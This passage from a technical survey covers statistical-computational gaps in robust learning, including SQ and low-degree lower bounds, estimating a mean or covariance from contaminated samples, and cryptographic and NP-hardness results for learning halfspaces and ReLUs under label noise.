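A low-degree test evaluates a polynomial p on all n examples together, so unlike a statistical query it can multiply coordinates of different examples. The polynomial counts as a good distinguisher if its averages under the hidden structure and under pure noise differ by more than its standard deviation under pure noise. Evaluating a polynomial of degree k takes about (nd)^(O(k)) time, so low-degree tests are fast.

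Lower bounds for SQ algorithms and low-degree tests usually agree, even though the two follow different rules. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*. Both bounds depend on the correlation χ(u, v) between two hidden structures u and v drawn at random. SQ bounds depend on the tail of this correlation, meaning how large it is among the most strongly correlated pairs. For tests on k examples, the best distinguisher of any degree separates the two averages by √(E[(1 + χ(u, v))^k] − 1) standard deviations, which depends on the correlation's moments. A bound on the moments gives a bound on the tail, and vice versa.

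By one direction of their theorem, if an SQ algorithm solves the testing problem with far fewer than 2^(k/2) queries, each as accurate as n/3 examples allow, then some polynomial of degree at most k² in 4nk examples is a good distinguisher. By the other direction, a good distinguisher of degree k on n examples implies, in the simplest case, that the problem's statistical dimension is at most 2^(O(k)). The statistical dimension is a variant of the SQ dimension based on average correlations. It is the largest q for which the average of |χ(u, v)| is at most 1/n over every set of pairs with probability at least 1/q². The theorem changes the number of examples only slightly, whereas directly simulating one kind of algorithm by the other can raise it from n to a power of n, which would obscure the difference between d and d² examples.

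The equivalence needs a condition, as the random network with a planted group of mutual acquaintances shows. If the whole network counts as one example, the single query "does it contain k people who all know each other?" detects the group, since the model ignores the computation needed to evaluate a query. Low-degree polynomials fail on the same problem when k is well below √n, where n is the number of people. To exclude such cases, Brennan and colleagues require that no function of a few examples can distinguish the hypotheses using high-degree terms alone. Adding a little noise usually ensures this. Replacing each coordinate independently, with a small probability, by a fresh random value shrinks high-degree terms much more than low-degree ones. For some families, such as Gaussians that differ only in their means, a different argument works without the noise. The hidden-direction problem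 also meets the conditions for the equivalence, according to *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024).

Wein cautions that the result equates two methods of proving lower bounds, not the two classes of algorithms. A small statistical dimension doesn't guarantee that a good SQ algorithm exists, and for some problems SQ algorithms need many more examples than one would expect from the dimension.

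### Sum-of-squares programs and polynomial thresholds

The sum-of-squares method is a family of convex programs that lies outside the SQ model, because its constraints depend on individual examples. For the hidden-direction problem, the program searches for values that could be the averages of products of up to D coordinates of an unknown v, given the data. If no such values exist, this certifies that there is no hidden direction. A larger D makes the program more powerful but increases its running time, which is about d^(O(D)).

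Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues proved that this method also fails when A matches the first m moments, assuming that the higher moments of A are not too large and that A is not concentrated on a few points. For any fixed δ > 0, the program very probably cannot rule out a hidden direction when it is given fewer than d^((1 − δ)(m+1)/2) purely Gaussian examples and D is well below √(log d / log log d). The sample bound is nearly optimal, since a simple spectral algorithm succeeds with about d^((m+1)/2) examples. The limit on D is much weaker because it grows so slowly with d. Ignoring constants, it is about 2 for d = 1,000 and about 3 for d = 10^12, so the implied running time grows only slightly faster than any polynomial.

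Certifying that no structure exists can be harder than detecting structure when it is present, so failure to certify is not necessarily evidence that detection is hard. However, Wein notes that sum-of-squares bounds proved by pseudo-calibration, the technique used here, implicitly contain a low-degree lower bound for detection.

Another extension concerns the definition of success for low-degree tests. Requiring the averages of p under the two hypotheses to be far apart compared with its standard deviation makes the bounds easier to prove but excludes some tests that work. A polynomial might usually be positive under one hypothesis and negative under the other, yet have a very large standard deviation because it takes extreme values on rare samples. Comparing it with a threshold would still give the right answer most of the time. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower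 Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, proved the first nontrivial lower bounds for all such polynomial threshold tests.

They prove that if A matches the first m moments, for even m, and the sample has fewer than d^((1/4 − c)m) examples for some constant c > 0, then no threshold test whose degree is below a small power of d works well. The probability that such a test accepts differs by at most 0.11 between Gaussian data and data with a hidden direction. The proof replaces Gaussian examples with hidden-direction examples one at a time. Each replacement barely changes the probability because a low-degree polynomial, suitably smoothed near its threshold, usually varies little along a random direction.

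The bound exceeds d examples only when m is greater than 4, so it adds nothing for the contaminated example with three matched moments. It is also weaker than the SQ and low-degree bounds, which reach about d^(m/2) examples. It cannot be raised to match them for every A, because for a particular choice of A, a threshold test of degree about log d succeeds with roughly d^(m/4) examples, where the other bounds suggest that no efficient test should. It is not known whether threshold tests keep this advantage when χ²(A) is finite.

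## How hard is it to estimate a mean or a covariance from poisoned samples?

The hidden-direction problem leads most directly to lower bounds for estimating a mean, which involves no labels. Suppose clean data come from a Gaussian with an unknown mean μ and variance 1 in every direction, and an attacker controls a share η of the sample. The error of an estimate is its distance from μ. The plain average works about as well as any other estimate on clean data, but a single forged point can ruin it. Moving one of n points by a distance R moves the average by R/n, and the attacker can make R as large as they like.

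Deleting points that lie far from all the others limits how far an attacker can move the average. But clean points in 1,000 dimensions already lie at a distance of about 32 from μ, so forged points can too. An attacker with η = 0.05 who places all the forged points in the same direction from μ moves the average by 0.05 × 32 = 1.6. Taking the median of each coordinate does no better. Forged points that are large in every coordinate move each median by only 0.066, but over 1,000 coordinates these shifts combine to a distance of 2.1. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the polynomial-time estimators known before 2016 could guarantee only an error of order η√d.

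### The Tukey median

In 1975 John Tukey extended the median to higher dimensions. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point.

Any hyperplane through μ has half of the clean distribution on each side. The attacker can delete at most a share η from either side, so the depth of μ is at least 1/2 − η, ignoring sampling error. The Tukey median is at least as deep. Let s be its distance from μ, and consider the hyperplane through the median perpendicular to the line joining the two points. The side away from μ holds a share 1 − Φ(s) of the clean data, where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function, plus at most η of forged data. This total must be at least 1/2 − η, so Φ(s) is at most 1/2 + 2η. For η = 0.05, s is at most about 0.25 in any dimension. In general the error is O(η), and on the order of d/η²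 samples are enough.

Two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0.25 apart share 90 percent of their mass, so an attacker who alters 5 percent of the data can make them look identical. Any estimator will then be off by at least about 0.125 in one of the two cases.

Hopkins and Li (2019) point out in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* that computing the Tukey median is NP-hard for worst-case points. This leaves open whether a fast method can reach the same error as the Tukey median when the clean points are Gaussian.

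### The spectral filter

In 2016 a group that included Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart introduced a fast algorithm whose error does not grow with the dimension. It works because forged points cannot move the average far without also raising the variance. To move the average by Δ in some direction, they must be about Δ/η away in that direction, which adds roughly Δ²/η to the variance along it. The attack that moved the average by 1.6 raises the variance along its direction from 1 to nearly 50.

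The filter computes the covariance matrix of the data and finds the direction of largest variance. If that variance is close to 1, the filter returns the average. Otherwise it projects all points onto that direction, removes those that lie farther out than Gaussian tails can explain, and starts again. Each round's cutoff removes more forged points than clean ones, so the process stops before it has discarded much clean data.

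The filter's error is O(η√log(1/η)), slightly worse than the Tukey median's. The extra factor comes from attacks that leave the variance unchanged. With η = 0.05, the attacker can delete the farthest 5 percent of points on one side and put their replacements 2.3 standard deviations out on the other side. This moves the average by 0.22 but leaves the variance along that direction at 1, so the filter removes nothing. For smaller η, the deleted points lie farther out, at about √(2·log(1/η)), so deleting each one moves the average more.

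Requiring a fast algorithm increases the error only modestly here. The factor √log(1/η) is 1.7 when η is 5 percent and 3.7 when η is one in a million.

### Canceling the moments of a shifted Gaussian

An algorithm could try to catch such attacks by checking third, fourth and higher moments. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2017 that the attacker can cancel those as well.

Suppose the true mean lies at distance s from the origin in an unknown direction v. The clean data follow N(s, 1) along v, and the attacker wants the first m moments of the poisoned data in that direction to equal those of N(0, 1). The attacker adds a polynomial p of degree m to the density between −C and C, with C about √log(1/s), and leaves the density unchanged elsewhere. This means deleting points where p is negative and inserting them where p is positive. The m moment conditions and the requirement that the total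 mass stay the same determine p.

When m = 1, η = 0.05 and C = 2, the attacker lowers the density by 0.025x at each x between 0 and 2 and raises it by the same amount at −x. This moves 5 percent of the data and lowers the mean by 0.133, so a sample whose true mean is 0.133 averages zero after the attack.

To cancel more moments, the attacker must alter more of the samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues expanded p in Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal on an interval, and proved that a shift of s requires altering at most a share of order s·m²/√log(1/s). An attacker who can alter a share η of the samples can therefore produce a shift of order η√log(1/η)/m². The hidden-direction bound then implies that SQ algorithms have great difficulty finding v, and therefore also estimating the mean accurately, since an accurate estimate would reveal v.

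The resulting theorem holds for every whole number M up to a small constant times √log(1/η), provided that d is at least some power of log(1/η). To get the error down to order η√log(1/η)/M², an SQ algorithm must do one of two things:

- make 2^(Ω(d^(1/12))) queries, which is at least d^M, or
- ask a query with tolerance below about d^(−M/6), which corresponds to about d^(M/3) examples.

Beating the filter by a factor of M² thus requires complexity d^(Ω(M)). Reaching O(η) requires M to be of order log(1/η)^(1/4), which exceeds every constant as η shrinks, so no fixed polynomial in d is enough, and the filter is essentially optimal among polynomial-time SQ algorithms. But M grows extremely slowly. If we ignore the unknown constant, log(1/η)^(1/4) is 1.9 when η is one in a million and 2.5 when η is 10^−16. The same paper contains an algorithm that reaches O(η) in about d^(O(√log(1/η))) time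 by filtering on higher moments, so the true complexity lies between that and the lower bound of d^(Ω(log(1/η)^(1/4))).

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a similar theorem for covariances, with error measured in spectral norm, which is the largest error in the variance along any direction. The filter achieves an error of O(η·log(1/η)), while the optimum is O(η). Achieving an error of order η·log(1/η)/M⁴ again requires at least d^M queries or a tolerance below about d^(−M/6), for M up to a small constant times log(1/η)^(1/4).

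### Why Huber's attacker is easier to beat

Both theorems rely on an attacker who deletes clean data, so they hold under bounded contamination but not under Huber contamination.

Huber's attacker can hide only a small shift s from someone who checks just the mean and the variance. Along v the data follow (1 − η)·N(s, 1) + η·E. To bring the overall mean to zero, E must have mean −(1 − η)s/η. To bring the overall variance to 1, the average of x² under E must be 1 − (1 − η)s²/η. That average must be at least the square of E's mean, so s ≤ η/√(1 − η). With η = 0.05, the hidden shift is at most 0.051. Deleting points would lower the variance and allow larger shifts, but Huber's attacker cannot delete points.

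Under Huber contamination, an algorithm published at about the same time as the SQ bounds reaches error O(η) for means in polynomial time. It also reaches O(η) for covariances, in time polynomial in d multiplied by a factor that grows slightly faster than any polynomial in 1/η. Resisting the two kinds of attacker therefore takes different amounts of computation, even though the best achievable error is of order η against both.

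### When the cost is in samples

Other gaps, in the number of samples needed, remain even under Huber contamination. Just to estimate the variance along every direction to within a factor of 2, the known polynomial-time methods need about d² samples, whereas a number proportional to d is enough with unlimited time. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that an SQ algorithm using substantially fewer than d² samples needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d.

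The attack behind this bound is a stronger version of the earlier example with two forged clusters. With η still at 0.05, the clean variance along v is now 0.16 and the clusters are centered at −4 and +4. The combined data again have variance 1, so a learner who relied on the sample covariance would overestimate the variance along v by a factor of six. In 1,000 dimensions, d is a thousand and d² a million. For this particular attack, the correlation between two typical hidden directions is about 9 × 10^−6, which puts the cost at around 110,000 examples. (The printed proof lets η shrink like 1/log d, which is too fast for its own bound on the chi-squared size. The argument works for a small fixed η once d is large.)

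The other example is a mean with only k nonzero coordinates out of d. On clean data, it is enough to average the sample and keep the k largest coordinates, which takes on the order of k·log d samples for constant accuracy. With contamination, about k·log d samples still suffice if computing time is unlimited, but the known fast algorithms need about k²·log d. For k = 30 and d = 10,000, these expressions are about 280 and 8,300. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that SQ algorithms with substantially fewer than k² samples need more than polynomially many queries, provided that d is at least 8k².

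The attacker here only has to cancel the mean by adding a cluster of points on the opposite side of the origin. If the true mean has length ε, this raises the variance along v by about ε²/η. The increase is spread over k² entries of the covariance matrix, so each changes by only ε²/(ηk). Sampling noise in each entry is about 1/√n, so the change becomes noticeable only when n reaches about k²η²/ε⁴.

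### Evidence from planted cliques

Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, obtained the same formula from a reduction. They showed that, if a variant of the planted clique conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate a k-sparse mean to within ε from fewer than k²η²/ε⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also requires that k be well below √d and, for some very small η, that a number-theoretic condition hold. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 16, whereas an estimator with unlimited time needs only 4 times as many samples. The gap between the two sample requirements disappears once ε exceeds about η√k.

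The conjecture concerns the random network with a hidden group of mutual acquaintances, except that the solver gets a hint. Suppose a million people include a hidden group of 500, and someone divides them all into 500 blocks of 2,000 and reveals that each block contains exactly one member. This "leaked secret" reduces the uncertainty about the group from about 6,200 bits to about 5,500. Brennan and Bresler conjecture that finding the group remains infeasible at the same group sizes as without the hint. For sparse means, they use a version with two separate populations, where only acquaintances between them count.

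The hint helps because the reduction has to turn the network into something with a very different structure. The corruption must come from the hidden group, whose location nobody knows. A simpler reduction that converted the network into clean samples and then corrupted a share η of them itself would prove nothing, because whoever ran it would know which samples were corrupted and could give the estimator that information, leaving an easy problem. Knowing the blocks makes it possible to rotate the data so that the group's position determines which samples appear corrupted.

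No reduction from the ordinary planted clique problem is known for this gap, so the result depends on a newer and less tested conjecture. Brennan and Bresler support that conjecture with low-degree bounds and, for some variants, SQ bounds. A search through small groups finds a planted clique among n people in time n^(O(log n)), so a reduction from planted clique cannot show that a problem takes longer than that. The reductions also work from a variant in which members of the group are only somewhat more likely to know each other, where no such search seems to succeed.

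### Evidence from small-set expansion

Hopkins and Li study clean data that are not Gaussian. If we know only that the data have variance at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error is of order √η, because a share η of the clean points can lie 1/√η from the mean, and nobody can tell whether they are genuine. Fast algorithms reach this error. If the fourth moments are also bounded, an algorithm with unlimited time can reduce the error to order η^(3/4). With η = 0.01, that is 0.03 instead of 0.1. In 2019 no polynomial-time algorithm was known to improve on √η without further assumptions.

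SQ bounds cannot explain this gap, because an SQ algorithm already reaches the lower error with polynomially many queries. Every known way of processing the answers takes exponential time, but the SQ model does not count that time.

Hopkins and Li instead start from a problem about networks. The expansion of a set of nodes is the probability that one step of a random walk from a random node in the set leaves the set. Raghavendra and Steurer's small-set expansion hypothesis is that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which every set of a certain small size has expansion close to 1 from networks in which some such set has expansion close to 0. The reduction uses eigenvectors of the network to turn each node into a point, so that the points have variance 1 in every direction. A small set that the walk rarely leaves becomes a cluster far from the center, which makes some fourth moment large.

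Checking that the moments of a dataset are small would therefore solve the network problem. The check stays hard even if it only has to distinguish a dataset with one large moment from one in which any fixed number of moments behave like those of a Gaussian. The known robust estimators rely on such checks, so this result rules out one way of improving them, but not an estimator that works without the check.

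A second theorem covers every estimator, but for a different class of distributions. A distribution is resilient if removing any share η of it moves the mean only a small distance. Hopkins and Li proved that a polynomial-time estimator with error well below √η for sufficiently resilient distributions would refute a stronger hypothesis, in which the network contains only one poorly expanding set of the given size. The set must be unique because a second one would form a distant cluster in the clean data, which would then not be resilient. Hopkins and Li call their hypothesis nonstandard. They knew of no way to refute it, but nobody seemed to have studied it before.

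### Attackers too weak to prevent small errors

Against Huber's attacker, no estimator can get its error below order η. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) considers a weaker attacker who can only make data go missing. For each possible point x, the attacker picks a probability between 0 and η that x is replaced by a blank. Against this attacker, an estimator can make its error arbitrarily small with enough samples.

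The densities of N(0, 1) and N(ε, 1) at x differ by a factor of about e^(εx), which stays within 1 ± η until |x| reaches about η/ε. Within this range, selective deletion can make the two distributions look the same. They still differ outside it, but so little of the data lies there that a learner needs about e^((η/ε)²) samples to tell them apart, ignoring constants in the exponent. In d dimensions, about d/ε² more samples are enough, but the known method examines the tails along exponentially many directions.

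Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that an SQ algorithm with error below a small constant times η needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or about d^((η/ε)²) samples, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. If η is four times ε and d is 1,000, these formulas give 9 million samples with unlimited time and 10^48 for a fast algorithm. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches the bound by using moments to find a small set of suspicious directions and searching the tails only in those directions.

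The same exponent appears in Diakonikolas and Gao's work on regression with clean inputs and corrupted responses. Median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute errors, is a linear program and reaches an error of order σ(√(d/n) + η), where σ is the standard deviation of the ordinary noise in the responses. With unlimited computing time, an estimator can reduce the second term to η/√log(nη²/d) when n is large, so the error tends to zero even if η stays fixed.

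The improvement comes from examples with large inputs, where a forged response has less effect on the estimated slope. With a single input variable, the learner only needs to discard the examples with small inputs and run median regression on the rest. In high dimensions, all Gaussian inputs have nearly the same length, so the learner has to look for large values along every direction separately. Diakonikolas and Gao proved that reaching an error of σε requires either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω((η/ε)²)), and they proved a corresponding low-degree bound. With polynomially many samples, a fast algorithm of either type therefore cannot get below an error of order ση. It loses little accuracy at realistic sample sizes, since √log(nη²/d) is only 2.8 with d = 1,000, η = 0.05 and a billion samples.

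## How hard is it to fit a halfspace or a ReLU when nothing is known about the inputs?

All those estimators rely on some knowledge of the clean data, such as that they are Gaussian or have bounded variance. The developer of the spam filter has no such knowledge about email. In this distribution-free setting, an attacker who changes only a few labels can defeat every known fast algorithm.

With clean labels, a linear program quickly finds a halfspace that classifies every training example correctly. If an attacker has flipped 100 of 10,000 labels, the developer would first have to work out which 100 to ignore, and there are more than 10^241 ways to choose them.

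Random guessing has an error of 1/2 on any data. Daniely (2015) reports in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* that the best known fast algorithms are guaranteed to do better only if OPT, the error of the best halfspace, is at most about (log d)/d, which is 0.7 percent for d = 1,000. If the best halfspace classifies 98 percent of the mail correctly, its 2 percent error is above that limit, and the developer has no known fast method that guarantees even 51 percent accuracy.

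### When the output must be a halfspace

Complexity theorists have known since the 1970s that ERM for halfspaces is NP-hard, but for a long time they could not rule out a fast algorithm that came close to the best halfspace. By 2002 they had shown only that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 84/85 of the largest possible number of correct labels.

*New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) closed this gap, as did Guruswami and Raghavendra independently in the same year. For any small constant δ, even if some halfspace labels a 1 − δ share of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a 1/2 + δ share correctly. For example, if OPT is 0.001, no polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a halfspace can guarantee an error of 0.499 unless P equals NP. Guruswami and Raghavendra's version holds even if every feature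 is binary, such as whether a word occurs in a message.

Feldman and colleagues start from systems of linear equations over the real numbers. They prove that it is hard to satisfy even a small share of the equations when some solution satisfies almost all of them. In outline, an equation a·w = b becomes two labeled examples, one requiring a·w − b to be above −τ and the other requiring it to be below τ, for a small tolerance τ. Every w meets at least one of the two conditions, so it gets at least half of the labels right. To do better, w must meet both conditions for some equations, which means nearly solving them. This works only if every w misses most equations in the hard systems by a wide margin.

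Later results showed that the problem stays hard when a simpler rule fits most of the examples, or when the learner can choose from a wider class of outputs. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved that it stays NP-hard even when a conjunction, such as "contains 'lottery' and does not contain 'meeting'", fits a 1 − δ share of the examples. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extended the 2006 result to learners that may output the sign of any polynomial of fixed degree.

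These results do not apply when the learner may output another kind of model, such as a decision tree or a neural network. The proofs recover a solution to the NP-hard problem from the weights of the learner's halfspace, and an arbitrary program has no such weights. Daniely identifies the learner's freedom to output any program as the main obstacle to deriving hardness of learning from NP-hardness.

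### Hardness for any output, from random XOR formulas

Earlier work suggested that letting the learner output any kind of hypothesis would not help much. Feldman and colleagues showed that, if a certain lattice-based cryptosystem is secure, no fast learner of any kind can beat a coin flip on halfspaces, but their result covers only noise rates very close to 1/2. According to Daniely, the results known by 2015 did not even rule out a fast learner whose error is always within a factor of 1.001 of OPT.

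Daniely's own theorem excludes far more, provided that random XOR formulas are hard to refute. A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints on N unknown signs, each +1 or −1. Every constraint picks K of the unknowns, reverses some of them, and requires the product of the resulting signs to be +1. If the constraints are random, every assignment satisfies only about half of them. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can distinguish such a formula from one in which some assignment satisfies, say, 99 percent of the constraints. (If an assignment satisfies all of them, Gaussian elimination finds it.)

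The reduction turns each constraint into a labeled input. With probability 1/2, it leaves the constraint unchanged and labels it +1. Otherwise, it reverses one of the K signs and labels the result −1. An assignment that satisfies 99 percent of the constraints predicts 99 percent of these labels, whereas for a random formula the labels are independent of the inputs.

The rule "multiply K signs" is not a halfspace, so the reduction also has to change how it presents the inputs. The product depends only on the sum of the signs. For K = 100 random signs, the sum is an even number between −20 and 20 about 96 percent of the time. Over these 21 values the product alternates between +1 and −1, so a polynomial of degree 20 in the sum can match its sign at each of them. The reduction therefore gives the learner all products of up to roughly √K·log K entries of the constraint as separate features. The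 polynomial is a weighted sum of these features, so its sign is a halfspace. In Daniely's simplified version of the proof, this halfspace errs on at most 2 percent of the examples, 1 percent because the assignment violates some constraints and 1 percent because some sums are unusually large. The signs in a real formula may not behave like random ones, so the reduction first checks that every small group of unknowns appears about as often as expected. If one does not, the formula was not random and the reduction can stop there.

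The learner may use any polynomial number of examples, and the proof needs more than it could memorize, because memorizing the sample would give low error even on random labels. The simplified proof assumes hardness for formulas with N^(K/4) constraints, while the examples have only about N^(√K·log K) features. For large K, the number of examples therefore exceeds any fixed power of the number of features, and no output that a fast learner has time to write down can fit that many random labels.

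The full theorem starts from a formula that may be much noisier and reduces the noise by taking majority votes over groups of constraints. For any constant OPT above zero and any c, it rules out a polynomial-time learner with error below 1/2 − 1/d^c. If K may grow like a power of log N, the same holds even when OPT is as small as 2^(−(log d)^(1−ν)), for any ν > 0. This is smaller than any power of 1/log d but larger than 1/d, so the gap between it and the (log d)/d that fast algorithms can handle is small. Requiring the clean classes to be well separated does not help the learner. Daniely also proved a version for SQ algorithms that has the same small OPT and needs no unproven assumption.

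### Learning with Errors

Random XOR formulas are conjectured, but not proven, to be hard on average. Cryptographers prefer problems whose typical instances are provably as hard as the worst instances of some other problem, and Learning with Errors (LWE) is the standard example.

LWE concerns linear equations in which numbers wrap around at a whole number q. The secret s and the random x in each sample are both lists of r whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. Each sample consists of x and the number y = x·s + z modulo q, where z is a small random error. The task is to distinguish such samples from ones in which y is a random number from 0 to q − 1. Here are four samples with q = 7, r = 2, the secret s = (3, 5), and errors of −1, 0 or 1.

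| x | x·s | x·s modulo 7 | Error | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 13 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (3, 1) | 14 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| (2, 6) | 36 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 32 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Without errors, the first two samples would determine the secret. With errors, solving the first two equations gives (2, 2), which is off by 2 on each of the other two values of y. Elimination fails because multiplying and adding equations also multiplies and adds their errors. In this toy case one can collect more samples and try all 49 secrets, but with r = 500 there are more than 10^422 secrets to try.

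In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) state the usual assumption that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(r^β) for any β below 1, when q is at most polynomial in r and the errors are of order √r. A reduction from lattice problems supports this assumption. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of r independent vectors. The gap shortest vector problem is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector of a given lattice has length at most some L or more than αL, where α is polynomial in r. A fast algorithm for LWE would yield a fast quantum algorithm for this problem on every lattice.

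### From LWE samples to labeled examples

Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, extended this guarantee to halfspaces. The proof uses a continuous version of LWE, in which x is a standard Gaussian vector, the secret is a direction w, and y = γ(w·x) + error, taken modulo 1 instead of modulo q, with γ about 2√r.

The reduction labels x as +1 if y is close to 0 and −1 if y is close to 1/2, and discards it otherwise. (In the toy instance, one could treat 0 as positive and both 3 and 4 as negative. The reduction would then label (2, 6) as +1 and (4, 4) as −1, and discard the other two samples.) If y is random, it carries no information about x, so no predictor of the labels does better than a coin toss. If there is a secret direction w, the positive examples lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to w, spaced 1/γ apart, and the negative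 examples lie in layers halfway between them.

A polynomial in w·x that changes sign between neighboring layers separates the two labels. It can separate only a limited number of layers, but the outer layers contain few examples. For example, with r = 100 and γ = 20, the positive layers are 0.05 apart. A polynomial of degree 160 can classify all layers within 2 units of the center correctly and be positive everywhere beyond them, so it misclassifies only the outer negative layers, which hold about 2.3 percent of the examples. As in Daniely's proof, the polynomial becomes a halfspace if the features are all products of coordinates up to degree 160.

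Tiegel chooses r slightly larger than log d, so that time exponential in r exceeds every polynomial in d. If either the gap shortest vector problem or a related lattice problem is hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time learner of any kind can achieve error below 1/2 − 1/poly(d), even when OPT is as small as exp(−(log d)^(1−c)) for a constant c between 0 and 1. These values are essentially Daniely's, but they now follow from the worst-case hardness of a lattice problem.

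The hard examples, however, are very large. When r = 100, each would have more than 10^73 features. The theorem describes how difficulty grows as d tends to infinity and gives no figure for a filter with 1,000 features. The hard distributions are also highly artificial. Feldman and colleagues remark that simple methods such as the perceptron seem to work despite noise in practice.

### Massart noise

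In Tiegel's construction, the best halfspace is right on nearly all inputs and always wrong on the rest. An attacker on the spam filter could do something similar by labeling every genuine invoice as spam. Massart noise rules this out because each input x has a probability η(x) of receiving a wrong label that, though unknown to the learner, never exceeds a limit η below 1/2. Equivalently, the attacker may choose each message's label only with probability η, and so can mislabel at most about an η share of the invoices.

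Fast algorithms for learning halfspaces have existed since the 1990s for the case where every label flips with the same probability. Uneven probabilities are much harder to handle. In 2003, Avrim Blum still listed as open whether any efficient learner could reach an error of 49 percent, even for simple "or" rules, when flip probabilities vary but never exceed 1 percent (1 percent Massart noise).

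Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, answered yes with a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches error η + ε for all halfspaces. Take the threshold to be zero. The algorithm looks for weights w that minimize the average of

(err(x) − λ)·|w·x|,

where err(x) is the probability that the sign of w·x disagrees with the label at x, and λ is slightly larger than η. This amounts to a convex problem, because the average equals that of a penalty of (1 − λ)|w·x| for each wrong answer and a reward of λ|w·x| for each right one. The true halfspace has err(x) = η(x), which is below λ everywhere, so its average is negative, and the minimizer's average must be negative too.

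The minimizer may still be a poor classifier overall, but there must be some cutoff T for which its error is below λ among the examples with |w·x| ≥ T. Otherwise the average could not be negative. The algorithm classifies the examples beyond this cutoff by the sign of w·x, sets them aside, and starts again on the rest. Extra preprocessing ensures that each round removes a reasonable share of the examples. The final classifier is a list of halfspaces, each with its own cutoff, and a new message gets its label from the first one that applies.

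An error of η can be much larger than OPT. If the labelers mislabel one confusing newsletter 10 percent of the time and label everything else correctly, η is 0.1. If that newsletter makes up 1 percent of the mail, OPT is 0.001, one hundredth of the error the algorithm guarantees. An algorithm with unlimited running time can reach OPT + ε from a polynomial number of examples.

Lower bounds for SQ algorithms were evidence that this gap is real, and Diakonikolas and colleagues proved it for all polynomial-time algorithms under the LWE assumption. When η is a small constant, no such algorithm achieves error below a constant multiple of η, even if OPT is as small as 2^(−(log d)^(1−ζ)) for any constant ζ > 0. The SQ bounds are slightly stronger and rule out any error below η.

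The proof again produces layers along a hidden direction, but Tiegel's layers would violate the Massart condition because every label in the outer negative layers contradicts the polynomial. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore make negative examples rare, with a share of about η, and let the layers widen with distance from the center. Near the center, the positive and negative layers are separate, and a polynomial distinguishes them almost perfectly. Farther out they overlap, until the positive layers cover everything. There, positive examples outnumber negative ones at every point, so the negative labels are consistent with noise at a rate of order η. A learner that cannot find the hidden direction can do little better than always answering +1, which gives an error of about η.

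### ReLUs

For ReLUs, clean labels make the task easy for much the same reason as for halfspaces. If the label y is positive, then w·x must equal y, and if y is zero, then w·x must be at most zero. These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the weights.

Under squared error, a linear function is easy to fit even when the labels are corrupted, because least squares finds the best fit by solving one system of equations. A ReLU is harder to fit because of its flat part. If the learner knew which examples the best ReLU maps to positive values, finding the weights would be a convex problem. The learner can identify those examples from clean labels but not from corrupted ones.

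Manurangsi and Reichman proved in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) that finding the weights with the smallest squared error on a training set is NP-hard for a single ReLU. Even coming within an almost polynomial factor of that error is NP-hard. For a network of two ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard even if some choice of weights fits the data perfectly. Like the 2006 theorems on halfspaces, the result for one ReLU applies only to algorithms that must output a particular kind of function, in this case a ReLU.

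*Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) removed that restriction. It shows that no polynomial-time learner, whatever kind of function it outputs, can guarantee a squared error within a constant factor of the best ReLU's, however large the constant. For instance, an error of 0.001 for the best ReLU does not guarantee that a polynomial-time learner can reach 0.1. The theorem holds for SQ algorithms without further assumptions, and for all algorithms if random XOR formulas are hard to refute. It also covers sigmoids, the smooth S-shaped functions used in older neural networks. Gaussian inputs make the problem easier. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) notes that polynomial-time algorithms with weaker guarantees exist in that case.

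Assuming Massart noise helps less for ReLUs than for halfspaces. *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise* (2021) gives an efficient algorithm, but it needs the inputs to be sufficiently spread out. No efficient algorithm with a useful guarantee was known without such a condition, and *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) proves that, in that case, no efficient SQ algorithm can get within a constant factor of the best error.

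## How much easier does fitting become when the inputs are Gaussian?

The hard distributions behind those results are artificial, and a learner that knows the inputs follow a standard Gaussian can do much better. For any fixed ε, it can achieve error within ε of the best halfspace's in time polynomial in d, even if an attacker chooses the labels. But the exponent of this polynomial grows like 1/ε², and several kinds of lower bounds suggest that no fast algorithm can avoid this growth.

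### Polynomial regression with absolute loss

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2008), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, fit a polynomial to the labels instead of a halfspace. For a chosen degree k, their algorithm has two steps:

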